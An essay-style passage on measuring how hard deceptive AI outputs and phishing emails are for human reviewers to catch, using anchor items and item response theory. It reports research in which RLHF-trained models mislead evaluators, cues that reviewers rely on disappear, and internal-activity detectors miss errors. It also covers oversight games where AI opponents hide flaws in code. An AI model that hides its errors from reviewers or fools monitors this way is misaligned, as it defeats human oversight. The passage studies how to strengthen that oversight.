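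A study needs about 40 reviewers per flaw to distinguish a flaw that 20% of reviewers catch from one that 40% catch, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. Hiring that many is affordable for emails, since Winokur and colleagues paid each participant $12 for about an hour's work. But if each AI output took ten minutes to judge, having 30 people judge 146 of them would take 730 hours.

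Reviewers don't all have to judge every output, as long as their assignments overlap. If 20 reviewers each judged 60 outputs, they would make 1,200 judgements, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each. Instead, all 20 could judge the same ten outputs, and the other 50 could be divided evenly so that four reviewers judge each one. That takes 400 judgements, or 20 per reviewer, and about 67 hours in total.

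The ten shared outputs are called anchor items because they put everyone's results on the same scale. Suppose one group of reviewers catches 60% of the bad anchor items and 50% of the bad outputs in its own batch, while a second group catches 40% of each. The second group's batch is easier despite its lower catch rate, because that group found it no harder than the anchor items, while the first group found its own batch harder. The anchor items should also include sound outputs, so that the team can compare how readily each group flags outputs.

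Overlap saves effort mainly by letting the team compare batches fairly. It doesn't make an estimate from four judgements more precise. If an output's true detection rate is 20%, the standard error is still 20 percentage points. Four reviewers per output are enough to estimate what a type of cue contributes across many outputs, but a team that needs the miss rate of one output should make it an anchor item or recruit more reviewers.

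*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that giving separate groups of raters isolated batches added variation between batches, so a study needed more data to reach a statistically significant result. The best number of raters per item also rose when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items, from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Calculations that treat every judgement as independent can therefore underestimate how many reviewers are needed.

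*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a project that used the same kind of anchoring. In it, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments for hate speech. Most people saw only a tiny fraction of the comments, but 70 comments each received more than 200 sets of ratings, and these comments anchored the common scale.

### When a model can grade instead

AI models could do much of the grading cheaply, but a team should first check each model as it would check a new human grader. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when different people have rated different items, as long as each item has ratings from at least three people. The test repeatedly replaces one person's rating of each item with the model's and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement among the people alone. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by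 no more than a tenth, after allowing for sampling error. For example, if the human graders' agreement is 0.60, the mixed group's must be at least 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried this on 20 datasets with 18 models. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each used the prompting method that suited it best. The second figure is probably a little too high, because choosing the best of several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Success depended heavily on the task, so a model that passes for one kind of output may fail for another.

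About 100 items are often enough for the test. With three human graders, a team needs about 300 grades before the model can replace anyone, so the test is worthwhile only if the team has many more outputs to grade. Omar and colleagues also advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The people in Shin's study agreed less than that on a similar measure, so a model that matched them would have matched mostly noise.

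A model can also be consistent without being a good grader. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI raters of student writing differed less in strictness than human raters did. But with two tasks and two raters, the AI raters' scores had a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the human raters' scores.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models answer the same questions about hate speech as the human raters. On a question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (0.758 on a measure similar to kappa), but the thresholds between their answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more hateful comment. Agreement figures alone would not have revealed this problem. For difficulty grades, a team could correct a model that is consistently too strict by subtracting its strictness,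 but if the model confuses the levels of the scale, the team would have to merge levels or use another model.

Passing such a test shows that a model grades as people do, which is useful only if human grades predict what human reviewers miss. The team still needs human reviewers to check whether they do, because AI reviewers may misread different cues than people do.

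## How difficulty changes as models and reviewers change

If managers caught 35% of the deceptive outputs in last year's test but only 29% in this year's, the new outputs may be harder to detect. The managers may also be less able to detect deception, perhaps because experienced ones left or the team replaced their AI assistant. Or the grading rules may be out of date because a feature that used to reveal deceptive outputs no longer does, so outputs that the team graded as easy may now be hard to detect.

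These kinds of difficulty drift can happen together and cancel each other out. A steady catch rate may mean that nothing has changed, or that better reviewers are facing harder outputs.

### How AI has changed phishing

Phishing provides examples of each kind of drift. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested several kinds of email on 7,741 people at a university. Generic emails drew clicks from 4.1% of recipients when written by a person and 3.7% when written by AI. Emails tailored to each recipient drew clicks from 10.0% when AI did the tailoring and 24.2% when people did it by hand, though only 99 people received a hand-tailored email. All the emails went out within the same two weeks, so the tailored ones probably were harder to resist.

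The gap between tailored and generic AI emails may be smaller than it looks because the tailored ones went only to people with some public information online, and click rates on the generic emails varied from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on how much information was online about the recipient. People with little or moderate information online clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the tailored emails, respectively, but those with the most clicked significantly less often. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI wrote vaguer emails when it had more information.

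The same study may show recipients changing. Czybik and colleagues closely modelled the human-written generic email on two exercises from 2024, in which 374 of 6,259 people clicked (6.0%). The click rate may have fallen to 4.1% because staff had learned to recognise this type of email. But Czybik and colleagues also mention holidays and inactive accounts, which would lower the rate without anyone becoming more careful.

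Earlier experiments suggest that AI models improved quickly at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar one with 101.

| Type of email | Click rate, 2023 | Click rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
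| Ordinary phishing (control) | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Designed by people with expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The AI-written emails had a much lower click rate than the experts' emails in the earlier study and about the same rate in 2024. More trusting participants probably don't explain the change, because clicks on the control emails and the experts' emails both fell. But the two studies had no email in common, so we can't tell how much harder the AI's emails had become to detect. Each group in 2024 had only about 25 people, so the 54% click rate has a margin of error of about 20 points. The comparison with experts was also uneven, since they wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored one to each person. Heiding and colleagues reported the same click rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language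 Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026).

A more recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), examined why tailored emails succeed by asking 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. The workers all knew that the emails were phishing, so the survey can't show how many would have clicked at work.

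The participants' comments support the idea behind premise alignment. Details that matched their work made an email more convincing, while wrong, vague or out-of-place details made them suspicious. As the emails became more detailed, people who said they wouldn't click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. A company that relies on staff reports could therefore get fewer warnings about the most convincing emails.

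### When few cues are left to count

Rozema and Davis point out that AI-written phishing can lack traditional flaws such as poor grammar, and question whether the Phish Scale will stay relevant. The scale's cue count would lose most of its value if nearly all emails had eight cues or fewer, even if every cue still worked as before. Those emails would all fall in the "few" category, and only premise alignment could separate them. Emails with medium or strong alignment would be rated "very difficult", and the rest "moderately difficult". The cue count couldn't explain why 4% of staff click on one of these emails and 24% click on another.

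Dividing the "few" category into narrower bands wouldn't help much, because the emails hardly differ in how many cues they have. In the invented model used earlier, each cue lowers an item's difficulty by 0.4 logits, so a standard deviation of 4 cues produces a spread in difficulty of 1.6 logits. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 cues, and each cue has the same effect as before, the spread is only 0.2 logits. That is well below the prediction error of 0.7 logits in the same example.

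A grade can also go wrong when a feature stops indicating what it used to. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) found in *PiMRef* that several existing phishing filters struggled with AI-written emails. Many such filters look for features common in past phishing, so a low suspicion score is now weak evidence that an email is safe.

Liu and colleagues argue that contradictions between an email's claims and the facts are a more stable signal. Their detector checks whether the sender's address belongs to the organisation the sender claims to represent. It caught 90.7% and 93.1% of the phishing emails in two conventional collections, and 86.4% in a collection written by AI. Better writing doesn't defeat this check, but the check can't expose an attacker who has taken over a real account at the organisation.

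This suggests that, in AI outputs, cues a reviewer can see just by reading will go out of date sooner than cues that require checking a source. A better writer could remove every awkward sentence from the pump summary, but the leak would still be in the full report. Tests built around familiar cues may come to overestimate how often reviewers catch deception. Winokur and colleagues trained participants on some of the emails' cues before the test, so the 74.7% catch rate may not apply to emails without those cues.

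### Wrong answers that became more convincing

AI outputs can become harder to check even if nobody intends it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that get high ratings from people or from an automatic stand-in for their judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected people's ability to catch wrong answers.

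The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. None of the reviewers knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with feedback specific to the task and once with general feedback from chatbot users.

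| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific feedback | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.0 |
| Questions, general feedback | 46.7% | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.8 |

The last column converts the acceptance rates to the scale used in item response theory (IRT), assuming the reviewers' ability stayed the same. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because reviewers used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it removed some cues that reviewers relied on. Arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and faulty programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for first.

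The size of the effect may not apply to current systems, because Wen and colleagues used small models, two tasks and short time limits. But their results also give reason for caution about automated reviewers. They tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to produce them (an AUROC of 0.993), but did little better than guessing on the errors of the model trained with RLHF.

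The later studies of human reviewers by Jain and colleagues and by Shenoy and colleagues don't address change over time, because neither compared outputs from weaker and stronger models.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did compare models of different capability, but their overseers were AI models too. They gave each model two ratings like those of chess players, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill as the opponent:

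P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

This is the Rasch model in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 rating points. Engels and colleagues then compared the ratings with each model's general capability. They expected ratings to stay flat at first, because a model too weak for a task gains nothing from being slightly stronger. Ratings should then rise steadily and flatten again once a model does the task as well as possible. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game.

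The effect of capability on ratings varied widely across four oversight games. When the overseer judged a debate between two models, stronger overseers did better, but stronger debaters gained almost nothing. When the overseer looked for hidden flaws in code, the opponents' ratings rose steeply with capability, while the overseers' ratings hardly rose. But the stronger opponents gained mainly by producing code that worked, and their working flaws were no harder to detect.

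Because the slopes are unequal, upgrading a reviewing tool along with the model it checks may not keep difficulty constant. As an invented example, suppose both gain 100 points of general capability, which raises the tool's rating by 20 points and the model's by 100. A tool that used to win half its games would then win 39%. On another kind of output, the tool could gain more than the model, so a team should measure each kind separately.

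### Separating harder outputs from better reviewers

A team can tell these changes apart by giving this year's reviewers some of last year's outputs as anchor items. In the table, zero on each panel's scale is the level of that panel's average reviewer, and the catch rates are for an average reviewer checking an output of average difficulty.

| | Last year's panel | This year's panel |
|---|---|---|
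| Difficulty of anchor items | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Catch rate on anchor items | 35% | 45% |
| Difficulty of new items | – | 0.9 |
| Catch rate on new items | – | 29% |

The anchor items look 0.4 easier to the new panel. If the items themselves haven't changed, the new panel must be 0.4 more able. To place the new items on last year's scale, the team adds that difference back:

0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3

Last year's average reviewer would have caught only 21% of the new items. If the anchors are typical of last year's outputs, the fall from 35% to 29% is therefore the net effect of two larger changes. The outputs became harder by 0.7, and the reviewers improved by 0.4.

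The link between the two years is only as precise as the anchor results. With ten anchor items and 20 reviewers on each panel, the shift of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.2. The difficulty of the new items could therefore be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7 on the old scale, even if the team knew exactly how hard the items were for the new panel.

Anchors can also show whether the grading rules are out of date.

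| What has changed | Results on anchor items | Results on new items |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are harder | About the same as before | Reviewers miss more, as the grades predict |
| The reviewers or their tools | All shift by a similar amount | The grades are off by that same amount |
| The link between features and difficulty | Items with certain features shift more than others | The grades are wrong even after correcting for the panel |

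Difficulty will change unevenly across types of deception. For example, a new tool that checks references would make false references easier to catch but would not help reviewers notice missing test results. The grading rules would then need updating to account for the new tool.

### When the anchors themselves change

Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's own difficulty or discrimination. It is hard to separate from a change in the panel's skill because the data show only how items compare with one another. Suppose three anchor items look 0.4 easier to the new panel and a fourth looks 1.4 easier. The panel may have improved by 0.4 while the fourth item became 1.0 easier, or it may have improved by 1.4 while the other three became 1.0 harder.

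Both accounts fit the data equally well. Most people would prefer the first because it requires fewer items to have changed, but that preference assumes that fewer changes are more likely. Averaging all four shifts would give 0.65 and put the new items at 1.55 instead of 1.3.

In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), the choice of anchor changed which exam questions seemed to differ in difficulty between two groups of students. Both groups took exams with the same 13 kinds of question. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ. Choosing another anchor moved all the differences up or down together.

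Statistical methods can reduce the problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes procedures that drop suspect anchors and repeat the analysis until the set stops changing. It also notes that a longer set of anchors can give a more precise link but is more likely to include an item that has changed. The method in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchors with more responses and leaves out those with unreliable estimates in either period.

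Small panels will rarely detect drift in a single item's difficulty. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) gives an example from educational data with about five responses per item in each period. A question's success rate would have to rise from 50% to 92% between periods for the change to be detectable. Teams that review AI outputs often have no more responses per item than that.

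Leaks are one thing that tends to spoil an anchor. A reviewer may tell a colleague about the item, or an AI assistant may have trained on a published copy of it. Zhou and colleagues include a separate rating for how unusual a question is, because an AI system may answer a familiar one from memory.

An anchor can also become unreliable without being leaked, because reviewers may remember it from last year or have learned to recognise similar outputs. In the university phishing study, Czybik and colleagues received only 19 complete responses to a follow-up survey, but these suggested that people found the human-written generic email less plausible than the AI-written ones. The researchers think this was probably because it resembled messages people had seen in earlier training.

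Writing style also becomes dated, so a summary from an old model may stand out among newer ones and make reviewers suspicious before they check anything. Rewriting it in a current style doesn't solve the problem, because the result is a new item whose difficulty is unknown.

All of these usually make anchors look easier, so using more anchors won't average the errors out. If leaks accounted for the whole shift of 0.4 in the example, the reviewers would not have improved. The new items' difficulty would be 0.9 on the old scale, and the team would have overestimated it by 0.4.

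Keeping some items unused offers some protection against leaks and familiarity. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a simulated pool of 500 exam questions in which the researchers replaced any question that seemed to have changed and always kept at least five that no test-taker had seen, to help estimate the current group's ability. A team could likewise calibrate extra anchors at the start and keep some of them sealed. If later reviewers do unexpectedly well on the anchors already in use but not on the sealed ones, leaks or familiarity are the likely reason. The style of the sealed items will still become dated.

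Zhou and colleagues define each level of their scales in words, with example questions, so the levels don't depend on which AI systems take the test. Written definitions could also keep ratings of cues and contextual fit consistent over the years. But they couldn't show whether reviewers respond to those features as they used to, so the team would still need to compare the grades with how often reviewers miss the deception.

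### Outputs that nobody catches

If none of 20 reviewers detects the problem with an output, the true detection rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, all 20 would miss the problem about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a panel of average ability, a 14% detection rate corresponds to a difficulty of 1.8. The data therefore suggest that the difficulty is at least 1.8, but they set no upper limit, because every higher value fits the result even better. Prior assumptions can produce a finite estimate, but its size then depends on them.

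The uncertainty is far greater with fewer reviewers. If all three reviewers miss a flaw, its detection rate could still be as high as 63%.

A test can no longer measure change once many outputs reach this ceiling, where no reviewer on the panel detects the deception. If the detection rate for an output falls from 1% to 0.1%, a panel of 20 reviewers will probably record zero detections both times. An anchor that everyone misses in both years also provides no evidence of whether the reviewers have improved.

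The ceiling is harder to see if reviewers only have to flag outputs without identifying what is wrong, because they will flag some undetectable outputs by chance. The warning sign is then a catch rate no higher than the false-alarm rate.

A team can bring such outputs back into range by using stronger reviewers, but it then has to estimate how ordinary reviewers would do. Suppose experts with an ability of 3 catch an output half the time, which puts its difficulty at 3. Under the Rasch model, which sets discrimination at 1, an average reviewer would catch it 5% of the time. That figure would be 18% if the output's discrimination were 0.5, and 1% if it were 1.5. The team can't estimate discrimination from experts who all have the same ability, so it also needs reviewers of intermediate ability.

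Reviewers also find more flaws when they have more time, but a test with extra time measures whether they can find the flaw at all, not whether they find it in the time they normally have. Extra time may change how tasks rank by difficulty, because an extra hour helps more with a 40-page report than with a one-page answer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help. Because AI assistance can affect reviewers' performance this much, the grading team has to repeat the anchor items whenever the reviewers' AI tool changes.

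Some tools may make a human difficulty grade almost irrelevant. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, its actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15%.

A team that wants to track difficulty over several years should keep one panel of reviewers working with the usual time limit and tools. It can report the share of deceptive outputs that this panel never catches, and use stronger panels to estimate how far those outputs exceed the difficulty the first panel can measure.

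### Grades as training targets

A difficulty grade would stop measuring detection difficulty as well as it used to if developers trained models on it. Suppose a developer rewards a model for outputs with low difficulty grades, hoping to make its mistakes easier to catch. The training would favour anything that lowers the grade, including oddities that graders count as cues but that don't help reviewers find the mistake. The average grade could fall even though reviewers missed as many mistakes as before.

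The same thing happened to human approval in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where RLHF raised approval without making the models much more accurate. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

Grades can also lose their meaning even when no AI is trained on them. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target click rate of about 2% may be able to meet it by sending its staff phishing tests that are easy to spot. A developer who does train on difficulty grades should set aside some outputs and reviewers that never influence training, and regularly check whether the grades still predict what those reviewers miss.
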